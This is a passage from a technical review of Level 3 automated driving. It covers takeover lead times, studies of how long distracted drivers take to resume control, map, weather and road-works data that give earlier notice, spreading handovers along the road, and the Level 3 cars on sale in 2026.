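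The result also depends on how the simulation describes the conflict. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, took hundreds of conflicts filmed by drones over German motorways and shortened the gaps between the vehicles to make them dangerous. They found that the results changed significantly when they replaced each recording with a simplified version like the regulation's, in which a vehicle that cuts in keeps a constant speed. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes estimating the probability that a skilled, attentive driver avoids the collision and setting a threshold for it, instead of relying on one simulated driver who either crashes or doesn't.

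The argument will outlast Regulation No. 157, because the new UN rules for automated driving keep the competent and careful driver as their standard.

### A checklist for setting the lead time

Before using the formula, a designer needs:

- the highest speed at which the car may be travelling when the demand begins
- the position of the event, measured to where the driver has to start acting
- a response window long enough for slow drivers
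- the duration of the whole fallback, including any lane change
- the deceleration that the road surface and slope allow on the day
- for events that only the sensors can reveal, the distance at which they reliably recognise that kind of event, with traffic in the way

Using the mean response time for T makes the result too short. Suppose drivers take six seconds on average and the slow ones take ten. At 130 km/h, a six-second window would put the demand 144 metres closer to the event than a ten-second window, and the car would start its automatic stop while many willing drivers were still reaching for the wheel. Using the attentive model driver's 1.15 seconds would be far worse, putting the demand about 320 metres closer.

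Sensing delay is easy to overlook because data sheets give ranges in metres. If a camera detects a blocked lane at 250 metres and the software takes a second to confirm it, a car travelling at 130 km/h has 214 metres left.

The assumption that the road is dry is most dangerous during the fallback, when nobody may be watching. If the designer has planned for braking at 4 m/s² but the surface allows only 2 m/s², a car travelling at 130 km/h will start braking at the calculated distance of 163 metres before the event and still be doing 92 km/h when it gets there.

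## How long drivers take to resume control safely

The lead time formula allowed ten seconds for the driver's response. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly people respond and on what counts as a response. A driver can have both hands on the wheel after three seconds and still not know there is a lorry alongside.

### The stages of a takeover

A driver who has been reading has to look up, put the magazine down, take hold of the wheel, switch the automation off and work out what the traffic is doing. It takes longer still to drive as steadily as someone who was driving all along. Most studies report a single takeover time, measured until the automation is switched off or the driver first steers or brakes, so they leave out the time needed to understand the traffic and drive steadily.

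*Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, by the German insurers' accident research body UDV, describes an older study that timed several stages of the takeover separately. UDV put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a static simulator, distracted them heavily while the car drove itself, and then asked them to take over. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports times for similar stages with real cars on a Swedish test track. Some drivers got the request 9 seconds before they would reach an obstacle, and others 18 seconds before.

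| Stage | UDV: 90% of drivers done by | Pipkorn and colleagues: average with 9 s / 18 s of lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s | 3.4 s / 2.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 6–7 s (and feet on the pedals) | 2.7 s / 2.7 s |
| Automation off | 7–8 s | 4.4 s / 5.0 s |
| Eyes staying on the road | not reported | 5.7 s / 9.3 s |
| First glances at mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s | not reported |

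UDV treated glances at the mirror and speedometer as signs that a driver was taking in the situation. Drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to make these checks after an automated drive, up to five seconds longer than people who were already driving manually when the same situation arose. Some drivers crashed or nearly crashed after taking over, but manual drivers did so about as often.

Other early studies gave even longer times for understanding the traffic and driving stably. The literature review in the British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) cites an experiment in which Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the positions well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. Rebuilding a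 traffic scene from memory is harder than driving through it, so these results probably overstate the time a driver needs to be safe. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took about 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car after automation. Still, all these figures are well above the usual takeover times.

### Average drivers and slow drivers

Research from before 2025 found that takeover times vary widely. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing critical was happening. The largest meta-analysis of that period, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), pooled 129 studies. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that its overall average was 2.72 seconds and that the averages it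 collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because the 19.79 seconds is itself an average, some individual drivers must have taken longer than 20 seconds.

The overall average is low in large part because of how researchers set up their experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that in most of them, the request came about seven seconds before a collision, when the hazard appeared. People respond quickly when they are about to hit something. The drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator were under no such pressure, and their situation was closer to that of a driver approaching a motorway exit.

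The British study is the most detailed recent study of this calmer kind of takeover. Researchers tested 97 people in two simulators, at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. Each person did eight drives, most of them while watching a film on a phone in a cradle, playing Tetris on a handheld phone, reading a magazine, solving a puzzle, drinking water, or moving cotton balls from a bag to a cup to simulate eating popcorn. After two to four minutes the car prompted them to take over, either because of road works while travelling at 109 km/h or because a traffic jam was clearing. They had up to 30 seconds and were told to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so".

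Average takeover times ranged from about 3.1 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do to 5.3 seconds for drivers holding a phone. The fastest takeover took 0.7 seconds, and the slowest, by someone reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. Timing stopped at UCL when the driver touched the steering wheel or pedals, but at Loughborough when the driver said "Ready to drive", which may explain why times at Loughborough were slightly longer.

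Drivers who took over quickly in this study had not necessarily stopped playing. At UCL, only 12% of participants had fully put away the handheld phone when they took over, compared with 83% at Loughborough. Many left the film running or the game's music playing, and some then tried to switch it off while driving. By contrast, some people at UCL put the cap back on their pen before taking the wheel. The UN rules require the car to suspend activities such as films and games on its own screens, but this does not affect a phone.

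Participants barely used the mirrors. From the takeover request to the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they spent on average about a quarter of a second looking at the rear-view mirror and a third of a second at the right-hand one. Five never looked at a mirror in any of their drives. This is the best recent evidence that drivers can take the wheel without understanding the traffic around them.

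In the road works drives at UCL, roughly half of the participants swerved noticeably after resuming control, but they did so about as often after doing nothing as after playing Tetris. Some of them complained that the simulator's steering felt too light or too stiff, which may explain the swerving.

### Why short and long lead times both cause trouble

Drivers take over faster when they have less time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), which the Delft review includes, drivers took over after an average of 2.1 seconds when the lead time was 3 seconds and 3.5 seconds when it was 11 seconds. An earlier review by McDonald and colleagues (2019) estimated that each extra second of lead time adds about 0.27 seconds to takeover time.

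Drivers given less warning take over faster but less safely. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given 5 or 7 seconds' warning steered later than manual drivers, strayed out of their lane, and braked or swerved two to three times as hard. A driver who needs three of five seconds to reach the wheel has two left for the manoeuvre, so a short takeover time can be a sign that the warning came too late. A manufacturer that judged its warnings by how fast drivers responded would wrongly conclude that later warnings work better.

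Lead time also seems to affect takeover time less once drivers have plenty of it. If takeover time kept rising by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of lead time, the Swedish drivers with 18 seconds would have switched off the automation 2.4 seconds later than those with 9 seconds. The actual difference was about 0.6 seconds, and the upper end of the researchers' 95% interval was 1.8 seconds. Drivers therefore had most of the additional lead time to look around.

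Liang and colleagues propose that the quality of a takeover follows an inverted U as lead time increases. Quality rises as the lead time grows past the takeover time, peaks, and then declines gently because very early requests are inefficient and annoying, or because a driver who sees nothing wrong takes them for false alarms. They inferred this curve from the literature, have not measured it, and call for experiments to quantify it.

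The evidence that takeovers get worse when the request comes too early is weaker than the evidence that they first improve with more time. In Sweden, drivers who got the 18-second request took 3.6 seconds longer than the others to return their eyes to the road for good. In another team's 2025 experiment with two-stage warnings, drivers paid more attention to their other task when the stages were 9 seconds apart than when they were 7 seconds apart. Shaw and colleagues (2020) saw many drivers glance at the road after a request and then go back to what they were doing. These findings concern wandering attention rather than crashes or near misses. Older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan (2020) even preferred 45 seconds to 15.

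One finding favors longer lead times and the other shorter ones, but too short a lead time is the more serious problem because drivers don't get the time they physically need. Drivers may waste some of a longer lead time, but designers can address that, for instance by telling them why they are being asked to take over.

### How large the takeover buffer should be

The Delft review covers 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025. Its main proposal is to split the lead time into the takeover time, which the system would predict, and the takeover buffer, which the designer would choose. Earlier researchers had calculated the buffer after an experiment to see whether the driver had had enough time. Setting it in advance leaves time for errors in the prediction and for the manoeuvre itself.

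Liang and colleagues estimated how much buffer drivers need after taking control. They took ten experiments that had recommended a lead time and subtracted the takeover time in each. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, which suggests that most of the lead time should come after the driver has taken control.

That 6-second average is less reliable than it looks, because in eight of the ten experiments the recommended lead time was the longest one the researchers had tried, or longer. A study that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not whether 12 would be better still. The average therefore partly reflects which lead times researchers chose to test, and many of them copied the 7 seconds used by Gold and colleagues.

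The same Delft group then tested the buffer in a simulator. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h, in three densities of traffic and with three levels of a memory task, and had to change lanes around a collision ahead. Nobody crashed. Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked most gently. Drivers with buffers of 4 seconds came no closer to a collision and steered no more sharply than those with 5 to 6 seconds.

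The experiment shows that drivers who responded quickly had smoother takeovers, but not that a 6-second buffer caused them. Every request came exactly 7 seconds ahead, so the buffer was whatever time remained after the driver had taken over. A driver with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds was one who had responded within two seconds. Such drivers may be more alert or more skilful, and might have driven well with less time. Heavier traffic also made the takeovers harsher. To test the effect of the buffer itself, the researchers would have had to assign different lead times. They also couldn't see whether overlong buffers make takeovers worse, since no buffer could exceed 7 seconds.

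The lead times that drivers asked for are more informative. They generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted a longer lead time. Drivers who had responded quickly typically wanted about 6.4 seconds left after taking over, and the rest wanted about 5.3 seconds.

For a planned event, the UN rules give a responsive driver a buffer longer than 5 to 6 seconds. In the 110 km/h junction example, the demand comes 13.8 seconds ahead at constant speed, so a driver who takes over after 5 seconds has nearly 9 seconds left. To leave 5 to 6 seconds for a driver who takes the full 10 seconds to respond, a designer would have to issue the demand 36 to 67 metres earlier.

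### The test track

Pipkorn and colleagues investigated whether poor takeovers in simulators were caused by automation itself or by the timing of the takeover request. Their participants were Volvo employees who did not develop automated driving. A driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation, using a second steering wheel and pedals. After the participant's car had followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, the car in front pulled out and revealed a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead. The participant had to steer or brake because the automation would not.

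All 48 participants in the analysis avoided the balloon car. Fifteen, the comparison group, had been driving with adaptive cruise control, which handles only speed and distance. The other 33 had been riding in automated mode. Those with the 18-second request slowed down a little and steered the most gently. Their peak sideways acceleration averaged 1.5 m/s², compared with 2.1 m/s² for the cruise control drivers and 2.5 m/s² for those with the 9-second request.

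Unlike in the simulator studies, both requests came before the hazard was in plain view, the later one about six seconds before. Drivers could put their things down and take the wheel, and then deal with the obstacle as any driver would. This suggests that much of the clumsiness in simulators came from having to take over and respond to the hazard at the same time. These results support an early request more than they support any particular number of seconds.

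In an earlier study with the same obstacle, drivers supervised an almost perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes and got no warning. About a third of them crashed. Many had expected the car to act, whereas a takeover request at least makes it clear that the driver must.

None of the 33 takeovers ended in a crash, but the true crash rate could still be almost 9%. The participants worked for a carmaker, had practised the handover several times that day and had no other traffic to deal with. Even so, three of them took noticeably longer than the rest to switch off the automation. Two had missed the two steering wheel buttons or pressed them too briefly. The third had been using a phone and a notebook with both feet up on the seat.

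### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is usually enough for an awake driver who only has to take control. In the German study, 90% of heavily distracted drivers switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds. In Sweden, 30 of 33 drivers did so within about six seconds.

The British researchers write that most participants took over within ten seconds, but elsewhere that many took far longer, and they don't give a percentage for either group. Their averages and standard deviations suggest that between 91% and 99% of takeovers after an activity happened within ten seconds, depending on the activity and the site. This assumes that takeover times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses and which Pipkorn and colleagues used for their own data. The estimate is rough because the times for many activities clustered around two or three values.

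Ten seconds is too short for a driver who should also understand the traffic. UDV found that it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of drivers to look at the mirror and the speedometer.

The slow minority of drivers matters because a motorway system will issue a great many demands. In the slowest condition in the British data, the handheld phone at Loughborough, drivers averaged 5.25 seconds. On the same lognormal assumption, a response window of that length would be too short for almost four drivers in ten. Covering 95% would take about 12 seconds, and covering 99% about 18. If 100,000 cars each issued one demand a day, covering 99% instead of 95% would prevent 4,000 unnecessary automatic stops a day. Designers therefore need a high percentile, but the six extra seconds require another 217 metres of foresight at 130 km/h.

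The Department for Transport treats ten seconds as the driver's deadline, but a driver who misses it can still take over during the automatic stop. If the car was travelling at 110 km/h, a driver who needs 12 seconds takes over at about 81 km/h. The danger comes mostly from the traffic behind and from a confused driver taking control while the car is braking.

On this evidence, ten seconds is defensible as a minimum for events that the car detects late, provided that it can keep driving safely in the meantime. It is a poor target for planned events, because the car has minutes of notice and could give nearly everyone 15 to 18 seconds before the automatic stop without needing more sensor range.

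Several kinds of driver are missing from the evidence:

- **Sleeping drivers.** None of the experiments described here timed people who had to be woken. The car's availability checks may take 30 seconds to catch a driver who has nodded off, and a demand could come in that interval.
- **Drivers after a long automated trip.** The automated drives lasted 30 to 60 seconds in the Delft experiment, two to four minutes in the British one and half an hour in Sweden. Nobody in them had been reading for two hours.
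- **Habitual users.** Every participant knew that a request would come soon. An owner whose car has not asked for help in three weeks may respond differently.
- **People who wear glasses.** The British study excluded them, although changing from reading glasses to distance glasses takes time.

Sleepiness is the most worrying of these. In a simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues, fatigued drivers given 5 seconds to take over braked harder and came closer to crashing than alert drivers did. Miller and colleagues (2015) found that only 6% of people who read or watched videos showed drowsiness, against 27% of those who had to supervise the automation. Letting drivers read or watch videos may therefore keep them awake, at least for the length of an experiment.

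### Fixed or adaptive lead times

Because drivers vary so much, the Delft researchers want the system to set the lead time by predicting how long the particular driver will take in the particular situation and adding a buffer. Their 2025 experiment suggests adding 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. Measured against the lead times drivers had asked for, this rule's average error was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds.

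This is a weak test, because the drivers had already told the researchers that 7 seconds was too short. A fixed lead time of 8 or 9 seconds might have done as well, but the paper does not compare one. No driver experienced an adaptive lead time either. The rule also gives some slower drivers less time, which is odd. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral thesis built on the same experiment, puts the switch at 3 seconds in one chapter and at 2 in another, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

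The larger obstacle is predicting how long a driver will take. Liang trained a model on 479 takeovers and found that 13 characteristics of the driver, including age, mileage and trust in automation, explained about 1% of the variation in takeover time. Adding drivers' ratings of their spare mental capacity raised this to 14%. But drivers gave those ratings in a questionnaire after each takeover, and a real system would need them beforehand. Liang suggests that a camera could estimate spare capacity from where drivers are looking and what they are holding, but this has not yet been shown.

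An approval authority can test a fixed lead time, drivers can get used to it, and it doesn't fail when a camera misjudges the driver. If an adaptive system gives a driver too little time and the car crashes, the manufacturer will have to explain why its software predicted a quick response. The UN rules also limit the benefit of adapting the lead time, because a system may lengthen the normal ten-second wait but not shorten it.

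Adaptive lead times are also not possible where they would help most. The thesis confines them to planned, low-urgency events, because only then can the system choose how much warning to give. But a generous fixed lead time has the fewest drawbacks in those events. When fog appears a few seconds ahead, the car can only slow down, because predicting that the driver will need 15 seconds doesn't make that time available.

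The British data provide the strongest argument for adapting the takeover window to the driver. Participants who were slow to take over after watching a film on the phone tended to be slow after other activities too. A fixed window that covers 95% of takeovers may therefore repeatedly be too short for the same few people. Liang's model did not include a driver's past takeover times among its 13 characteristics, but they may well predict takeover time better than age or mileage. A car could keep ten seconds as its minimum and request a takeover earlier when its driver has been slow before, or when the cabin camera shows that the driver's hands are full and feet are on the seat.

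## Getting earlier notice from maps, weather and road-works data

With enough information from outside the car, an unplanned event becomes a planned one. For example, a weather station inside a fog bank could report the fog ten minutes before an approaching car's cameras detect it.

Road authorities have studied how to supply that information. Their main project on the subject, Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving (TM4CAD), ran from 2021 to 2023 with funding from the Conference of European Directors of Roads.

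### Two axes for leaving the ODD

*Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023), the project's practical report, classifies the ways a car can leave its ODD by whether the system can predict the exit and whether the exit happens at a fixed place.

| | Fixed location | Variable location |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Motorway exit on the digital map | Road works that the operator has announced |
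| Unplanned | Ice on the road that the car discovers on arrival | Sudden dense fog |

A map can store an event's location once if it is fixed, but a variable location needs a data feed that someone keeps up to date. The project's sorting of events by location is debatable in places, since its tables count ice as fixed but snow and puddles as variable.

The other axis depends on what information the car has, so any condition can fall in either row. The UN rules list road works as an unplanned event, but here they count as planned once the car has been notified of them.

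To predict that a condition it needs will stop holding, the system also needs to know how that condition changes over time. ODD definitions usually leave time out. The project's sample definition excludes mist and fog, so read literally, even a brief patch of mist would end automated driving. Vreeswijk and colleagues argue that a momentary breach should not count as leaving the ODD. They propose attaching a time to each limit that could otherwise cause an unplanned exit, most likely in minutes for visibility. The car must then receive new values faster than the condition can change significantly, which for visibility means about once a minute.

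Suppose a system needs 200 metres of visibility. A station ahead reports 400 metres and, a minute later, 300. If the trend continues, visibility will reach the limit in another minute, so the system can act before then. If the station reported only every ten minutes, visibility could fall from 400 metres to 100 before the car received the next reading.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the value of each condition mathematically as a function of time and place. A limit is therefore met or broken only at a particular time and place. A car travelling at 110 km/h will reach a fog bank 12 km ahead in six and a half minutes, and the current visibility reading there is only an estimate of the visibility when the car arrives.

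### Values the car cannot sense

A car approaching fog may detect it but be unable to measure how thick it is. A roadside weather station can measure the visibility and send the figure to the car, which can compare it with its own limit. TM4CAD calls this "distributed ODD attribute value awareness". If the car needs a value and cannot get it, its automated driving system should not operate there.

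The road authority supplies the measured value, but the car decides whether to keep driving. The authority can't make that decision well, because a car that relies on cameras reaches its limit in thinner fog than one that also has radar or lidar. C-Roads, a European platform for connected road services, also lets road operators advise which levels of automation they consider unsuitable for a stretch of road, although it describes this as guidance only. A measured value is more useful than this advice for setting a lead time, because it lets a well-equipped car continue while a poorly equipped one starts its handover, whereas advice against Level 3 would apply to both.

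In 2023, using outside data to get earlier notice was mostly a plan. The developers TM4CAD surveyed expected their systems to get all their information from on-board sensors in the near term. Vreeswijk and colleagues expect systems to combine sensor and outside data later, in proportions that vary by place and time, but they warn that the more a system depends on outside data, the more a lost connection will impair it. A car that uses outside data to drive faster than its sensors alone would justify therefore needs to slow down when it stops receiving the data.

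### What each source can supply

| Source | Notice it can give | How fresh it must be | Main cause of location error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-definition map | The whole trip | Updated when the road changes | Changes since the last update |
| Road-works feed | From before departure | Updated whenever the site moves | Site differs from the plan |
| Short-range hazard message | Up to 33 s at 110 km/h | Sent as soon as the hazard changes | Hazard moves after the message |
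| Weather station | Minutes | About once a minute for fog | Fog lies between stations |
| Weather forecast | Hours | Renewed as the weather develops | Covers an area, not a stretch of road |
| Reports from other cars | Minutes | Depends on how many cars pass | Conditions change after the last car |

Maps are the best source of early notice for exits, tunnels and toll plazas. But a car's base map may not contain every fixed location where its ODD ends, and where one is missing, the map looks the same as it would if the ODD continued.

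Road-works feeds use standard formats, such as DATEX II in Europe and WZDx (Work Zone Data Exchange) in the United States. The more detail a record contains, the more a car can do with it. The location alone is enough for a timely handover. If the record also gives the speed limit and the open lanes, the system can judge whether it could drive through. A full lane layout with a recommended path might let the system drive through a site that it could not otherwise handle. The contractor on site knows the layout best, and the feed goes out of date when the contractor moves the cones without reporting it.

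Short-range messages travel by direct radio from a roadside transmitter or another vehicle. The European ITS-G5 standard has a range of up to 1,000 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in 28 seconds. A transition demand is due 14.5 seconds before the event, about half that time. However, the range is a maximum, and Vreeswijk and colleagues quote it for relative speeds up to 110 km/h. A car passing a roadside transmitter at 130 km/h exceeds that speed. Mobile networks reach much further, but their messages may pass through the servers of a road operator, a data broker and a carmaker, each of which can add delay.

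A weather station measures conditions at one point and can miss a fog bank a kilometre away. A forecast covers the area between stations but can't place the edge of the fog to within a few hundred metres. Forecasts are therefore good enough for choosing a departure time but much too coarse for timing a transition demand.

Other cars can report weather, road grip and traffic where there is no roadside equipment, and cars that have driven through road works can supply a path for those behind. This works badly on a quiet road at night, when the last equipped car may have passed an hour ago. According to Vreeswijk and colleagues, such reporting has spread slowly because it doesn't directly benefit the vehicles that do it.

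It is less clear how accurate these sources must be. For weather, road works and traffic jams, the project's use cases require a "sufficient level of accuracy and timely updates" and leave detailed quality requirements to a companion report. A designer can work out what is sufficient from the distance a handover needs, and then has to test each feed against that standard on the roads where the car will drive.

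### A road-works record that is 20 minutes old

An automated car is travelling at 130 km/h towards road works. It needs 524 metres for a ten-second response window and a gentle stop. Its record of the works is 20 minutes old, and the site has since moved 800 metres.

If the site has moved towards the car, the system still plans to issue its demand 524 metres before the recorded start, but that point is now 276 metres past the first cones. The car therefore reaches the works before the system issues the demand. The planned event has become an unplanned one that can only be detected late, by the car's sensors, which give about four seconds' notice at best with the minimum range of 150 metres.

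If the roadworks have moved farther from the car, the demand to take over comes 1,324 metres before them. The driver then steers along 800 metres of clear road for 22 seconds, which is a nuisance but puts nobody in danger.

Because only movement towards the car is dangerous, the designer can protect the lead time by adding a margin to the distance:

distance = vT + v²/(2a) + uτ + e

The first two terms are the response window and the stop, as before. In the third, u is the fastest speed at which the near edge of the event could move towards the car, and τ is the age of the record. The last term, e, is the location error at the time the record was made. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, describe a takeover trigger that contains only the first two terms, which are enough in their simulated traffic because the obstacle's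 position is always known exactly.

Here the site moved at 40 metres a minute, so a 20-minute-old record needs a margin of 800 metres, and the demand has to come 1,324 metres before the recorded start. With this margin, the driver takes over more than 22 seconds earlier than necessary at every site that hasn't moved. On a trip past five such sites, that adds up to less than two minutes of extra manual driving, which is worth accepting to avoid entering road works unprepared. Updating the record every five minutes would cut the margin to 200 metres and the extra driving to under six seconds a site.

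The age of a record matters far more when the event moves quickly. If the edge of a fog bank drifts towards the car at 10 km/h, a 20-minute-old record places it 3.3 km too far away. A motorway exit doesn't move, so an old record of it is as good as a new one and only the location error matters.

Slowing down is an alternative to the margin. A car whose sensors recognise road works at 250 metres can give the full ten seconds unaided at 72 km/h. It could slow to that speed before the 800-metre stretch where the works might begin, and issue its demand when it detects the cones. The driver would keep reading for longer but arrive 18 seconds later, not counting the time spent slowing down. The drawback is a slow car on a fast, clear road. This matters less where traffic has to slow down anyway, as at the site in TM4CAD's road-works case, which has a 70 km/h limit.

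### What more notice makes possible

With only a few seconds' notice, the car may be able to do nothing but stop. Vreeswijk and colleagues describe a draft international standard, ISO 23793, that ranks the ways to stop. The best is to stop on the hard shoulder or in a roadside parking place, followed by the slowest lane the car can reach, and then its current lane. Stopping in a straight line ranks last, and is for a car that can no longer sense its lane or steer reliably.

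An orderly handover is still possible about 15 seconds before the event at motorway speed. In TM4CAD's tunnel case, a crash has closed a tunnel on a motorway with no hard shoulder, and an approaching car gets a message about the closure when it is 2 km away. At 130 km/h that is 55 seconds, enough for even a slow driver to take over. Without the message, the car would detect the closure at the tunnel's signals and would have to stop in a live lane if the driver didn't respond.

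With several minutes' notice, the system can tell the driver how many minutes or kilometres remain before they must take over, and repeat the announcement as the car gets closer. It can also continue at reduced speed if the outside data show that it can handle the conditions at that speed. A message about a traffic jam lets an approaching car slow down before its sensors could detect the last stationary vehicle. A car in the jam whose system works only up to 60 km/h will leave its ODD when the traffic speeds up, so it needs advance notice that the jam is about to clear.

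Whether a car can reroute depends on where the exits are as well as on how early it is warned. If the last exit is 10 km before the works, a car travelling at 110 km/h needs the information more than five minutes before it would reach them. TM4CAD therefore recommends that road-works data reach cars before the last interchange where they could change route, and that news of a jam or a change in the weather go out immediately.

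Before departure, the driver can still choose another route, wait for fog to lift, or set off knowing which part of the trip they will have to drive. A system that can handle 90% of a route could offer the driver, at the start, a longer one that it can drive throughout. Cancelling the trip rarely makes sense for a private owner, who can drive the difficult part. A driverless vehicle has no driver to take over, so its operator may have to keep it in the depot or send another vehicle with a wider ODD.

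### Spreading handovers along the road

Earlier notice can create a new problem when every car uses it the same way. If automated cars are not allowed to drive themselves through road works, and each system keeps driving for as long as it safely can, all the handovers happen on the same few hundred metres of road. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-Assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes the danger with just two cars, which have little time and space to manoeuvre in dense traffic or close to the works.

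That work belongs to TransAID, an EU-funded project on places where many automated cars reach their limits. *Cooperative Automated Driving for managing Transition Areas and the Operational Design Domain* (Vreeswijk, Wijbenga and Schindler, 2020) sets out the project's three aims. The first is to prevent handovers, for example by sending cars a path around an obstacle. The second is to manage those that must happen, for instance by guiding a car to a safe place to stop. The third is to spread predictable but unavoidable handovers out along the road, which the roadside system does by requesting that some cars hand over earlier than others.

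A handover disturbs traffic mainly because the car first slows down to open a larger gap ahead, which gives the driver more time but forces the vehicles behind to brake. Wijbenga (2020), in *Meta-analysis of the results*, reports that handovers in TransAID's simulations had no significant effect on traffic flow unless the cars widened their gaps in this way. When they did, the disruption grew with the share of automated cars and with the number of handovers close together. Roadside advice reduced the number of automatic stops in all the project's use cases, but it often could not improve both safety and traffic flow, so an authority has to choose which to put first.

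The newest study of spreading out takeover requests, *Investigating Traffic Effects of Control Transitions in Level 3 Conditional Driving* (Alms and Wagner, 2026), simulated a German motorway with an imaginary zone closed to automated driving. Its normal traffic was matched to detector data. Either all the automated cars requested a takeover at the end of the permitted stretch, or a roadside unit spread the requests out. With up to 10% automated cars, the road carried almost as much traffic as it did without handovers. At 20% its capacity clearly fell, and the loss grew as the share rose further. Spreading out the requests recovered part of the loss but never all of it.

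Spreading also reduced dangerous encounters, which peaked when about 20 to 40% of the cars were automated. Most of these encounters were between different types of vehicle, probably because other drivers braked or changed lanes to get around cars that were slowing down. These effects arose almost entirely from successful handovers, since drivers took seven seconds on average and fewer than 3% missed the ten-second deadline. Xu and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which 7.7 to 16.2% of handovers ended in an automatic stop, so the disruption could be considerably worse with slower drivers.

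In the TM4CAD report, Vreeswijk and colleagues think it highly improbable that many cars would stop automatically at the same time and place, because every system has different limits. This is a good argument in the case of fog, where a camera-based car reaches its limit before one with radar. It is much weaker for road works or a tunnel that no Level 3 car may enter, because all of them reach their limit at the same place.

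The evidence for spreading out handovers still comes largely from simulation, and TransAID had very little real-world data to calibrate its vehicle models. Its tests with prototype cars on two German test tracks and on public roads in the Netherlands showed that the messages and manoeuvres work, but not how a motorway full of such cars would behave. Spreading out handovers also means that people whose cars hand over first lose some of the automated driving they paid for.

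Road authorities at TransAID's workshops also raised a legal problem: if a car treats outside data as a trusted part of its ODD, someone has to be responsible for the data's reliability. If a record is 800 metres out, the blame could fall on the contractor, the road operator, the data broker or the carmaker that set too small a margin.

### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

In early 2026, only BMW and Mercedes offered Level 3 cars in Germany, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system worked at up to 60 km/h and Mercedes's at up to 95 km/h, but both companies were already withdrawing them.

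BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) advertised a system for speeds up to 60 km/h, including in the dark. BMWBLOG reports that it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry weather below 3°C. A car can get the locations of toll plazas from a map and of many construction zones from a road-works feed, but it has to detect rain itself or rely on weather data.

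Outside data is much less important at 60 km/h, because the response window and the stop together require 201 metres, and a car's own sensors may cover that whole distance.

Limits can also change during a car's service life. Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) launched a service campaign in which dealers updated the Drive Pilot software to make the system available in more situations, including certain construction zones. Two cars of the same model may therefore leave their ODD at different places if only one has been updated. This is another reason for road authorities to send measured values and leave the decision to the car.

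Mercedes and BMW have both stopped offering their systems on new cars. Mercedes "temporarily scrapped" Drive Pilot in January, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. No other private car in the United States had let its driver look away. BMW dropped its system in April with the revised 7 Series. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes both decisions to the assessment that the technology is expensive and usable in only a few situations. Neither country now has a Level 3 system in a new private car, and the ones that Volkswagen and General Motors have announced are due in 2027 and 2028. Mercedes is working on a future version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto.

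China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models, under tight limits. A Changan may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing (China Daily, 2025). In April, TechInsights (2026) described these as regulated trials, "not commercial launches". By October the ministry was working on a second batch of approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

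Carmakers there are also testing at higher speeds. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in December that BYD already had several vehicles on the road under its permit. With the ten-second window and gentle stop in the UN rules, a car at 120 km/h needs 472 metres of notice, while the Changan needs 163 metres at its top speed.

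## Testing whether a system can tell that it will soon need help

Maps and data feeds cover exits, announced road works and reported fog. The car has to detect for itself when anything else will soon require human help, and testers have to measure how early it can do so.

### Three measures of foresight

Suppose a car drives itself for 100 hours and reaches 40 situations that it can't handle. It warns the driver before 30 of them and also gives 50 false alarms. Its recall, the share of these situations it warned about, is 75%, and its false alarm rate is 0.5 per hour. Neither figure means much alone, because a system that warned constantly would have perfect recall and one that never warned would have no false alarms. Testers therefore choose a false alarm rate, adjust the alarm threshold until the system matches it, and then measure recall.

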